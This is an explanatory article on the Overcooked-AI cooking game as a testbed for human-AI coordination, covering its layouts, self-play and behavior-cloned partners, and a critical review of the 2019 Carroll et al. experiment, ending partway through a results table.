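# Overcooked and the study of human-AI coordination in shared tasks

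## The cooking game and how partners are tested in it

Overcooked-AI is a research version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players control cooks who share a kitchen and try to serve as many dishes as they can before time runs out. In Overcooked-AI, two players make onion soup together and earn a single team score. Either player can be a person or an AI agent, a program that observes the kitchen and chooses an action at every step. Researchers use the game to study human-AI coordination, or how a person and an agent that have never played together divide a job, keep out of each other's way and finish it.

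Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the game because they knew of no existing environment designed to make coordination hard. By then, AI agents had reached expert level at Go, Dota and StarCraft, largely by practising against other AI agents, often past versions of themselves. Carroll and colleagues used a small example to argue that this training method suits competition better than cooperation. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person errs. When the payoff is shared, an agent that plans for a perfect partner picks the branch worth 8, but the person makes a different choice from the one it planned for, and both get 1. Their first results with people supported this argument, as agents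 that had practised with a model of human play outscored agents that had practised with each other.

### Rules and scoring

The kitchen is a small grid of floor squares, counters, pots, dispensers and serving points. Both players act simultaneously at each discrete timestep. A player has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the square the player faces. The player can pick up an onion from an onion dispenser, drop it into a pot, or put it down on an empty counter, where anyone who can reach it may collect it. The dispensers hold an unlimited supply of onions and dishes.

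To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and leave them to cook for 20 timesteps. One of them then fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and carries it to a serving point. Each delivery adds 20 points to the shared score. Carroll and colleagues ran episodes of 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means the players delivered ten soups. Because each soup cooks for 20 timesteps, a kitchen with one pot can make at most twenty soups in an episode, and the time spent filling and emptying the pot keeps real totals well below that.

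The score does not show who did the work, and one cook can earn a fair amount beside an idle partner. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of human pairs, which ran for about 1,200 timesteps, they discarded Cramped Room games that scored below 220 points, roughly what they thought one person could earn alone.

### The five original layouts

A layout is the map of one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues published five, and these remain the common reference points.

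- Cramped Room is a single small room with one pot at the top and a serving area at the bottom right, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes it. Either player can do every job. The difficulty is to keep the only pot busy without bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts the players in separate halves, with two pots in the middle that both can reach. Each player could cook and serve alone, but the distances differ. The left player has a serving point close to the pots and onions far away, and the right player has the reverse. The pair does best if the right player fills the pots and the left player serves.
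- Coordination Ring is a tight loop of floor squares, with onions, dishes and the serving point at the bottom left and two pots at the top right. Both players have to travel between these corners, and if they choose opposite directions they meet head-on.
- Forced Coordination separates the players completely. One side has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving point, so neither player can serve a soup alone and every item must cross a shared counter.
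- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central table, with onions, dishes, pots and serving point on four different sides. A player can carry each onion all the way round. Passing onions across the table is quicker, though Carroll and colleagues regarded this as a non-obvious strategy.

Most of these kitchens were meant to isolate one of two problems. The first is collision, which happens when both players want the same square or one blocks the other's path. Collisions concern the next few steps and end as soon as one player gives way. The second is disagreement about strategy, or who does which job, which can waste a whole episode even if the players never collide.

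Carroll and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a moment in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. One soup is ready, and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is near the dishes and the finished soup, but their side is better placed for onions. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent serves the soup. If the person reaches for a dish instead, an agent that assumes an optimal partner keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, so both players set out to serve the same soup and nobody fills the pot.

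*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) groups Cramped Room and Coordination Ring under motion, and Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit under strategy. Forced Coordination also belongs under strategy, because its wall prevents collisions. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it especially sensitive to roles and handover habits. The division is rough, since players can also block each other in Counter Circuit's narrow aisles. Later researchers have also questioned how much teamwork some of the layouts require.

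### How an agent learns to cook

An agent's policy gives the probability of each of the six actions in each situation in the kitchen. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy, plays many episodes, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Rewarding only delivered soup makes learning difficult, because an untrained agent acting at random almost never completes every step from onion to delivery. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave small bonuses for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced them to zero as training went on.

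The formal model is a Markov game with a shared reward. "Markov" means that the next state of the kitchen depends only on the present state and on what the two players do now. If the players follow policies π₁ and π₂, their expected return is

*J*(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward both receive at timestep *t*, and E denotes the average over everything left to chance. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early soups worth more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, the value Carroll and colleagues used in training, a 20-point delivery 100 timesteps away counts as about 7 points today. The scores they report are plain totals without the discount.

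*J* measures the pair's performance, so a policy can be judged only with a specified partner. The best response to a partner's policy π₂ is the policy π₁ that maximizes *J* when π₂ is held fixed. The best response to a slow or eccentric cook may be quite different from the best response to an expert.

Self-play avoids the question of which partner to train with by pairing the agent with copies of itself and training it to increase *J*(π, π). This needs no human data and often produces high scores, but the agent tends to settle on conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to divide or time a task, and it succeeds only if the partner's way is compatible. In Coordination Ring, for example, walking clockwise is a convention, and walking counterclockwise would work equally well. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one direction for a given part of the job and repeatedly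 collide with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, their agents used only the top pot, and when a person started filling the bottom one, the agent waited for a soup from the top.

In behavior cloning, researchers record human games and train a model to predict which of the six actions the person took in each situation, without using the reward. The resulting policy imitates the players, including their mistakes. Researchers in this field call it a human model when it serves as a training partner and a human proxy when it serves as a test partner. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and trained a model on each half, so that an agent would not be tested with the same model it had trained with.

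Most of this research aims for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, follow a narrower definition that requires a training algorithm whose separate runs produce agents able to play with one another. They treat this as a stand-in for the way people reason independently towards the same solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing such agents, define the goal as a high average return over whatever partners the agent will meet in use, including people. An algorithm could satisfy the narrower definition and still produce agents that confuse people.

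### Who plays the other cook

Researchers test agents with four main kinds of partner, and the same agent can look excellent with one and hopeless with another.

The easiest partner to test an agent with is a copy of itself. This self-play score measures how well the agent cooks when its partner shares all its habits. It doesn't show how well the agent would work with an unfamiliar partner, but a low score may mean the agent simply cooks badly.

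In cross-play, the partner comes from a separate training run, usually of the same method with a different random seed (the number that determines the random events in training). The score measures how well an agent copes with habits its partner developed independently. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per layout and tested every pairing. In Coordination Ring, the agents averaged 214 points with copies of themselves and 96 with each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, they averaged 278 with both kinds of partner.

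A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show good coordination if both scores are low. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods in Forced Coordination. One method scored 38 points when its agent played with a copy of itself and 43 in cross-play, a difference of only 5, but the pair served only about two soups an episode. Kang and colleagues also ran a harder version of cross-play, in which the partner comes from a different training method. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that self-play agents from new seeds can closely resemble the partners a method already trained with, so playing with them may not test coordination with unfamiliar partners.

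Testing with a human proxy measures how well an agent fits the style of play in the recordings used to train the proxy. The proxy can play any number of games, costs little once the recordings exist, and lets other laboratories repeat the test exactly. But the recordings can differ from real play. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* reports that 58% of the actions in the human data are "do nothing", and suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react. A proxy trained on such data may be more passive than the people it represents.

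Only a test with real people directly measures how well an agent works with a human partner, which is what researchers usually want to know. But the score still partly reflects the person's skill at adjusting, because people learn an agent's quirks within an episode and work around them, which a fixed proxy cannot do. Studies with people are also expensive and hard to repeat. Kang and colleagues needed 35 episodes from each of 40 participants to compare seven methods on five layouts.

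### Why raw scores rarely compare

The basic scoring has lasted. *MARS-RA* (2026), a paper on how to apportion credit among cooperating agents, still uses the five original layouts and a team reward of 20 per soup. Much else has changed since 2019. According to its current description, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the official software package, allows up to three ingredients in a soup, while the original rule required exactly three onions. Wang and colleagues added tomatoes, making five kinds of soup possible, and new kitchens such as Bothway Coordination, where both players can reach onions and pots. *CooT* (2025), a paper on agents that adapt to a partner during play, also reports results on five layouts, but only three are originals. OvercookedV2 restricts how far a player can see and adds randomness, which makes it a different problem from the original.

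Less visible changes also matter. The 2019 reinforcement-learning agents received the kitchen as 20 grids of information, while Kang and colleagues' agents received 26, from an implementation in which players cook potatoes. Episode length affects the total score, since a pair working at a steady pace scores twice as much in twice the time. Kang and colleagues gave their human participants 60 seconds per episode, which can't be converted into timesteps without knowing the speed of the game.

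Shared layout names are therefore weak evidence that two papers ran the same test. The table compares average self-play scores from two recent papers that used the same family of reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Layout | Gessler and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 253 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 500 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 287 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 200 |
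| Counter Circuit | 163 | 158 |

In three rows, the scores differ by at most six points. In Asymmetric Advantages the difference is 222 points, or about eleven soups an episode. A longer episode, a slightly different map or more effective training could each explain that gap without making the higher-scoring agent a better partner. Comparisons are safer within one paper, where every method is tested with the same map, episode length and partners. Dividing an agent's score by the score a best response gets with the same partner, as Wang and colleagues do, helps with comparisons across papers, but the result still depends on which partners the researchers chose.

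## The 2019 experiment: training with a model of human play

When Carroll and colleagues designed their experiment, self-play had a strong record in competitive games. OpenAI said its Dota system had played against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, over ten months of real time, by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019. Self-play agents had also done well on mixed teams with people, in Dota and in a capture-the-flag version of the shooter Quake. These results seemed to suggest that an agent strong enough to beat people would also make a good teammate for them.

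Carroll and colleagues thought that the mixed teams might have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill, since a very strong player can make a team succeed without coordinating with anyone. They also had an example of agents coordinating in a way that no human partner would immediately understand. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Agents that trained together had come to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play.

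### Why a surprise helps in competition and hurts in cooperation

The argument rests on two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right, the person then moves left or right, and the two moves determine the payoff.

In the competitive tree, the AI works backwards, assuming the person will choose their best replies. On that assumption, it would get less than 3 by going left and 3 by going right, so it goes right. The person then makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7.

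In the cooperative tree, the AI goes left, expecting the person to go right so that they reach the shared payoff of 8. The person goes left instead, and both receive 1, the worst result in the tree.

The same contrast holds in general, with *J*(π₁, π₂) again standing for the agent's expected return. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, suppose the agent follows the policy π₁* that has the best worst case, and call that worst case *v*. Then

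*J*(π₁*, π₂) ≥ *v* for every opponent policy π₂.

In a game with a shared reward, suppose the agent has learned its half of the best possible pair of policies, (π₁*, π₂*). Then

*J*(π₁*, π₂) ≤ *J*(π₁*, π₂*) for every partner policy π₂.

An unexpected opponent can never push the agent below *v*. There is no comparable limit on how far an unexpected partner can lower the team's score, and the partner can never raise it above the score the agent planned for.

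Trained agents only approximate these ideal policies, and the inequalities don't show how much a team loses in an actual kitchen, which the experiment was meant to measure. In a summary of the paper, the research group Vitalab (2019) lists three hypotheses: that a self-play agent does much worse with a person than with a copy of itself, that an agent trained with human data does better with a person than a self-play agent does, and that it also does better than an agent that simply imitates people.

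### The agents and the gold standard

Carroll and colleagues compared six kinds of agent, and trained the learning agents separately for each layout.

The self-play agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that keeps each update to the policy small.

Population-based training (PBT) replaces the single copy with a small group, here three agents. In each round, every possible pair plays together, and each agent learns while its partner's policy stays fixed. The algorithm then replaces the worst performer with a copy of the best and randomly raises or lowers some of the copy's training settings, such as the learning rate, by a quarter. Practising with several partners might help an agent cope with an unfamiliar one, but all three agents had the same network architecture, and copying the best performer tends to make a group more alike.

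The coupled planner does no learning. It first computes the quickest way for two cooks to move from any pair of positions to any pair of goals. It combines these routes into larger steps, such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish", and searches for the best joint sequence over the next three deliveries. It then carries out only its own first action, observes what the partner did, and plans again. It therefore always has a plan, even when the partner departs from the previous one, but each new plan assumes that the partner will act optimally from that point on.

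The imitation agent is a behavior-cloned model used directly as a player. Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly 16 games between people for each layout and trained the model on half of these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still draws its human proxies from them.

The human-model-trained agent uses the same cloned model as a practice partner. At each timestep the clone chooses an action *b* with probability π_BC(*b* | *s*), where *s* is the present state of the kitchen. If *P* gives the probability of the next state *s*′ after both players act, the agent faces a kitchen that changes according to

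*P*_BC(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π_BC(*b* | *s*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*),

where *a* is the agent's own action. The partner has become part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies, and the policy it looks for is the best response to the clone.

Training with the clone from the start worked badly on most layouts. The clone could already cook, so the agent tended to let it earn the reward alone and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with pure self-play, then steadily reduced its share to zero. In Cramped Room, this shift started after 500,000 timesteps and ended at 3 million. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where a pair earns nothing unless both players contribute.

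They also built a human-aware planner, which searches for the best plan assuming that the partner always takes the clone's most probable action.

A low score with the human proxy could mean that the agent coordinates badly or that the proxy is a poor cook. To separate these causes, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, the very partner it would meet in the test. If SP is the self-play agent, G the gold standard and H the proxy, the self-play agent's loss splits into two parts:

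*J*(SP, SP) − *J*(SP, H) = [*J*(SP, SP) − *J*(G, H)] + [*J*(G, H) − *J*(SP, H)].

The difference between *J*(SP, SP) and *J*(G, H) reflects the proxy's slowness and mistakes, which no partner could remove. The difference between *J*(G, H) and *J*(SP, H) is the reward an agent could recover by being better prepared for this partner. The split is approximate because the gold standard's own training was imperfect.

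| Agent | Partner it trained with or planned for | Tested with the human proxy | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Five layouts | Yes |
| Population-based training | Two other agents in training | Five layouts | Yes |
| Coupled planner | An optimal partner | Two layouts | No |
| Imitation agent | None; it copies recorded play | Five layouts | No |
| Human-model-trained agent | The behavior-cloned model | Five layouts | Yes |
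| Human-aware planner | The behavior-cloned model | Two layouts | No |

### Results with the human proxy

Each learning agent played 400-timestep episodes with the proxy from both starting positions. Carroll and colleagues averaged scores over 100 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. The self-play and PBT agents scored very well with agents of the same type but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match the imitation agent. The gold standard did far better than the imitation agent, so the proxy's limitations explain only part of the drop in score. The human-model-trained agent outscored both self-play and PBT and came closer to the gold standard.

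The clone was a better practice partner in some layouts than in others. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of the cloned models earned about as much with a copy of themselves as an average person did. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they earned significantly less, so an agent trained with such a clone learns to play with a partner quite unlike a person.

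In Asymmetric Advantages, the result also depended on which side the agent took. On one side, reinforcement learning worked poorly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner. When the agent took the other side, it and the proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues inferred that the proxy's role in that arrangement is hard to learn by reinforcement learning. The result also means that self-play agents do not always reach the highest score possible in a kitchen.

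Carroll and colleagues show their layout scores as bar charts, but later numbers from Kang and colleagues roughly indicate how much a self-play agent's score can fall when its partner changes. When a separately trained agent replaced the agent's own copy as its partner, the average score fell from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room, from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit and from 287 to 41 in Coordination Ring. These partners were other self-play agents, not models of people, so the figures illustrate the problem without reproducing the 2019 test. Scores fell much less in Coordination Ring for the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained, which suggests that the size of the fall depends on training details as well as the map.

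Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could run it on only two layouts, for 100 timesteps at a time, and they multiplied the scores by four to compare them with the other results. The coupled planner outscored the reinforcement-learning agents when each was paired with a copy of itself. Its score fell far below the gold standard when it played with the proxy, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved quickly and efficiently, and the proxy was much slower.

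A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did well. The human-aware planner, which had the other clone instead, did much worse and often earned little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues had made every player in these tests deterministic, so that it always chose the same action in the same situation. Once the planner and its partner returned to a situation they had already been in, they repeated the same moves for the rest of the episode. The simplification contributed to the failure, since a little randomness might have broken the loop. The failure still limits the claim that a rough human model is better than none. The rough model helped an agent that learned by trial and error with a partner whose actions varied, but not a planner that treated the model's most probable action as certain.

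### The test with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them with the self-play, PBT or human-model-trained agent. Each person played with only one type of agent (a between-subjects design), so nobody could carry over habits learned with another. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order.

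The human-model-trained agent had the highest average score in three of the five layouts and roughly equaled the better of the other two agents in the rest. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ more than expected from the variation within groups, found an effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-model-trained agent scored higher than the PBT agent (p < .01) and the self-play agent (p = .01).

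Because this test pools the layouts, it supports an overall advantage but cannot show an advantage in each layout. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that the error bars in the submitted figure were clearly apart in only two layouts (NeurIPS, 2019). Another reviewer asked whether the fixed order of layouts might have let practice affect the results. Every group followed the same order, so practice is unlikely to have favored one agent overall, but it does make the layouts harder to compare, since people reached the later ones with more experience.

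The result also depends on which games the analysis includes. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, about one in seven of the 300 expected from 60 people playing five layouts each. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail, because participants knew they were playing with an AI. The removals were spread fairly evenly across the agents, with 15 for PBT, 11 for self-play and 15 for the agent trained with a human model.

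With those episodes restored, the advantage over PBT remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Carroll and colleagues report the overall effect, F(2,250) = 4.10, as p < .01, although that F value gives a p of about .018. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis also counted episodes rather than people. Five games by one person are probably more alike than five games by different people, and ignoring this tends to make a result look more certain than it is. The evidence favors the agent trained with the human model, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

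Carroll and colleagues did not test the imitation agent with people, but argued indirectly that it would have scored lower than the agent trained with a human model. An imitator usually can't do better than the players it copies, so a person paired with one should score no more than two people would. In some cases, a person paired with the agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

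The argument applies only when the mixed pair beat the human pair. Vitalab counts five such cases among the ten combinations of layout and starting position, and judges the hypothesis about imitation unresolved. The comparison with human pairs is also slightly uneven, because those pairs played games of about 1,200 timesteps and Carroll and colleagues took their score at timestep 400. People who knew the game was about to end might have hurried to deliver a last soup, although Carroll and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

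Imitation is an important baseline, although a reviewer questioned whether it was a sensible one, since the aim is to work with a person and not to act like one. If a plain copy of human play did just as well with people, the recordings alone would account for the benefit, and the reinforcement learning would add nothing. The study with people supports training with a human model over training with copies of the agent, but does not show whether it beats simple imitation.

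### How the agents behaved

Carroll and colleagues also watched the agents play, and they present their observations as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while the agent trained with a human model used whichever pot suited the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the PBT agents stuck to one direction, much like the self-play agents, while the agent trained with a human model was more flexible. When carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if a person stood in the way. When carrying onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the person's route. Carroll and colleagues describe this as taking both leader and follower roles.

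The researchers call such an agent adaptive, in a limited sense. Its policy stayed fixed during the game, and its network had no memory of earlier moves, so it could not learn that a particular person always went clockwise. It chose actions based on the current situation, and practice with the clone had taken it through more of the situations that people create.

In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents always delivered a soup by stepping right and then down, even when a person was blocking the top right corner. Going down first would have avoided the person. After a few collisions, a person could work out the agent's route and stay clear of it.

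### Why the advantage shrank with people

The agent trained with the human model had a smaller lead with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people can adjust to an agent, while the fixed proxy cannot. Self-play agents benefit most from this adjustment because they have the most peculiar habits. The agent trained with the human model needs less help, and it could not learn to exploit a partner who adapts because its training partner never adapted.

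The clone also modeled real people less accurately than it modeled the proxy, which Carroll and colleagues had built in the same way from the same set of recordings. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) offers some evidence of what such clones miss. It compares recorded human games with games played by cloned models in three of the layouts, using the share of deliveries one player made and the share of onions that player put in the pots. The models did not cover all the ways people divided the work, so an agent trained with them would get little or no practice with some of those divisions.

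After the study with people, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but they did not repeat the study. The two sets of results therefore come from slightly different agents, so the change in the size of the lead cannot be attributed to the partners alone.

They did check directly how well each policy predicted what people would do. For every recorded moment of play between a person and an agent, they took the probability that a policy gave to the person's actual action. They then calculated the cross-entropy loss,

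*L* = −(1/*N*) Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the person's action in state *s*ₜ and *N* is the number of recorded actions. A lower value means better prediction. The cloned models predicted people fairly well, and the self-play and PBT policies predicted them poorly. For every model, Carroll and colleagues raised any probability below 0.001 to that level, which reduced the penalty for being confidently wrong. This helped the self-play and PBT policies most, and both still did badly.

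This fits the idea that self-play agents fail because they are prepared for partners like themselves, but does not prove it. A policy that predicts people badly has usually also encountered few of the situations people create, and an agent can play badly in an unfamiliar situation regardless of what it expects its partner to do.

### The rival explanation

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit might come entirely from more varied practice, whether or not the clone resembled a person. A cloned model acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so an agent that practises with it encounters a wider variety of states. The training schedule makes the two explanations harder to separate, because the human-model-trained agent practised with both the clone and copies of itself, while the self-play agent practised only with copies of itself.

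They thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. First, PBT should make an agent more robust by training it with several partners, but PBT agents failed with the proxy much as self-play agents did. This is weak evidence, since three similar agents that learn together may not add much variety. Second, the planner also did badly with the proxy. This is stronger evidence, because the planner can plan from any state it reaches, so no state is unfamiliar to it. A wrong expectation about the partner can therefore hurt performance even without any gap in experience. But the planner's result does not show how much of a neural network's drop in performance comes from that expectation, because a network can also fail in states it has never seen.

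A more direct test would train the agent with a partner that is as erratic as the clone but does not behave like a person. If such a partner helped as much as the clone, the human recordings would be unnecessary. The paper reports no such experiment, and Carroll and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

Carroll and colleagues proposed a different experiment, in which one agent would learn to play in arbitrary layouts. An agent that trains in one kitchen can settle on a habit that works only there, such as always using the top pot. An agent that trains in thousands of kitchens would need more general ways of coordinating, and they thought these might be the ones people use. That is uncertain, because a rule such as always passing on the left can apply in any kitchen and still fail with a partner who passes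 on the right.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained agents with varied artificial partners, and these agents scored higher than agents trained with a model of human play. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues examined whether agents fail with new partners because they lack experience. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) extended training to many kitchens, using 6,000 generated layouts, and tested agents with a human proxy as their partner.

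## Behavior-cloned partners as stand-ins for people

For each layout, the 2019 comparison used two clones trained on recordings of human play, one as a practice partner and one as a test partner. Later researchers kept the cloned test partner and often trained it on the same recordings. How far their results apply to people depends on how closely the clone resembles a human player.

### From recordings to a test partner

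Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After discarding broken and very low-scoring games, they had 17 usable recordings for Asymmetric Advantages, 16 each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 15 for Counter Circuit, and only 12 for Forced Coordination. The minimum score ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. Discarding low-scoring games removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove beginners, whom an agent would probably meet in use.

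They divided the joint recordings at random into two groups, then split each recording into two single-player records that pair every situation with one player's action. A game of 1,200 timesteps gives 2,400 examples, and the two groups together held about 36,000 examples per layout. They used one group to build the model for training agents and the other to build the human proxy for testing them. Within each group, they used 85% of the data to fit the model and 15% to check it.

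There was little human data for training a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues gave the clones 64 hand-designed features of each situation instead of the full grid that the reinforcement-learning agents received. These features include the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving point, and the nearest pot in each condition (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking or ready). Others give the player's own position, the direction it faces and whether it is next to an empty counter. No feature describes earlier timesteps, so the clone has no record of what its partner has been doing.

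The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. That comes to roughly 8,700 adjustable weights, written θ. Training looks for the weights that minimize the cross-entropy loss, the measure that the researchers later used to see how well each policy predicted people. Here it is

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log π_θ(*a*ᵢ | φ(*s*ᵢ)),

where φ(*s*ᵢ) stands for the features of recorded situation *i* and *a*ᵢ for the action the person took. If the model gives the person's action a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gives the action only 0.05, the example adds 3.0. Soup doesn't appear in the formula, so the clone learns to match recorded moves whether or not they helped.

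The trained clones sometimes kept repeating an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone act at random once it has stayed in the same position for three or more timesteps, and they noticed no significant side effects. But people also stand still on purpose, such as during the 20 timesteps a soup takes to cook, and a rule that checks only position would also interrupt a clone imitating that wait.

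Finally, they trained five models on each group, with different random seeds, and chose one training model and one proxy by hand. They looked for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model because they expected a clone to play somewhat worse than the people it copies. This imitates the skill gap between a clone and a person, but the two models may still share habits that people don't have.

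### How a small error grows

Behavior cloning works best in situations that resemble the recordings. Suppose a pot in Cramped Room holds two onions, and every recorded player in this situation fetched a third. The clone usually does the same, but it gives other actions a small probability, and this time it picks up a dish.

The clone is now holding a dish beside an unfinished soup, which nobody in the recordings did. In the most similar recorded situations, people held a dish beside a soup that was already cooking, and they waited. So the clone waits too, although the pot won't start cooking until somebody adds an onion. If its partner is waiting for the clone to bring that onion, both stand idle. After three timesteps, the random-action rule moves the clone, perhaps into another situation that the recordings don't cover.

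A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each timestep of an episode lasting *T* timesteps. If the clone recovers immediately every time, the expected number of wrong steps is ε*T*. If a mistake at timestep *t* spoils all the remaining *T* − *t* steps, the expected number is about

Σₜ ε(*T* − *t*) ≈ ε*T*²/2

as long as ε*T* is small. With one mistake per 2,000 timesteps and an episode of 400, the clone takes an average of 0.2 wrong steps in the first case and nearly 40 in the second. Real clones fall somewhere in between, since a random action or the partner's next move can return them to a familiar situation.

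Training an agent with the clone can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the score, including leading the clone into situations where its mistakes happen to help. Carroll and colleagues recognized this risk and suggested recording new games between people and the latest agent, retraining the clone on them, and repeating the process.

Even in familiar situations, a clone can also behave unlike any person, because it blends many players. If half the recorded players walk clockwise around Coordination Ring and half walk counterclockwise, a clone without memory may choose its direction again at each step and turn back halfway. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, considered training a separate clone for each person but could not collect enough gameplay from each one.

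*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this loss of variety by plotting whole games as points on a two-dimensional map, where similar styles of play should lie close together. The clone's games filled only part of the area that human games covered. Such a map can distort distances, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that clones miss some of the ways people divide the work. In response, Liang and colleagues built a richer model that generates many different partners.

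### Good predictions and poor play

Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the 2019 clones earned much less than people, have the fewest usable recordings. These layouts also depend more on handing over ingredients, which takes two well-timed actions by different players. As *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* points out, the weaker player limits the score in Forced Coordination because each player has a separate job. A low proxy score there may therefore reflect the clone's weakness more than the agent's.

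Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving those two layouts out. In *BCR-DRL*, a paper on rewards that encourage exploration, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) tested agents with clones in the other three because clones there score about as well as average players. This makes the test partners more competent, but average scores are a poor measure of how closely clones resemble people, since two cooks can serve the same number of soups while moving around the kitchen in entirely different ways. Hao and colleagues expect their method to work as long as the partner behaves consistently between training and testing, which a new human partner may not do.

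The action-by-action prediction test in the 2019 study is a closer check, and the clones did much better on it than the self-play and PBT agents. Even in their worst predictions, the clones gave the person's actual action a probability of roughly 1%. The comparison pools all five layouts, so a good average could hide poor predictions on the two difficult ones.

Inactivity also makes prediction easier. People do nothing 58% of the time in the human recordings, so a model that always predicts "do nothing" would be right 58% of the time but never serve a soup. The clones trained for *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* stayed in one place most of the time.

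In the prediction test, the clone receives a situation that a person reached, predicts one action, and then moves on to the person's next situation whether or not it was right. When the clone plays, its own actions determine what it faces next, so the prediction test also leaves out the errors that build up over an episode.

### Testing agents in unusual situations

Average reward can also hide an agent's failures, because awkward situations are rare in ordinary games. Knott and colleagues first tried testing agents with people, but people varied so much that only a very large sample would have given clear results. They then used unit testing, a software engineering practice in which a programmer writes down a difficult input and the correct output, then checks whether the program produces that output.

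Each of their tests places the agent in a kitchen where the right behavior is obvious and gives it limited time to act. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual situations.** The agent may be holding the wrong object, or there may be a finished soup on a counter, waiting for someone to deliver it. The right action is much the same whoever the partner is.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner may block a dispenser while the object the agent needs lies on a counter, or may be trying to get past the agent with a soup. In the second case the agent should move out of the way.
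- **Partners that require memory.** The partner stands still or acts at random. The agent has to notice this over several timesteps and take over the partner's jobs.

Knott and colleagues designed four new layouts for these tests and collected 28 to 31 usable human recordings for each. They created several versions of every test with slightly different starting positions, ran them 50 times, and used the share of successes as the score. For comparison, they calculated a "validation reward", the average reward an agent earned with 20 simulated people. Ten were clones the agent had not trained with. The other ten were planning-based human models, which pick a task from a list, then choose a route. Their settings can be adjusted for habits such as pausing or looking ahead. When the researchers fitted such models to recorded games, the chance of pausing at any timestep averaged 0.6, close to the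 share of inactivity in the 2019 data.

Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the human models. The table shows averages over the four layouts for the best clone and the best-fitting planning-based model.

| Measure | Behavior-cloned model | Planning-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual situations | 21% | 81% |
| Unusual partners | 45% | 74% |
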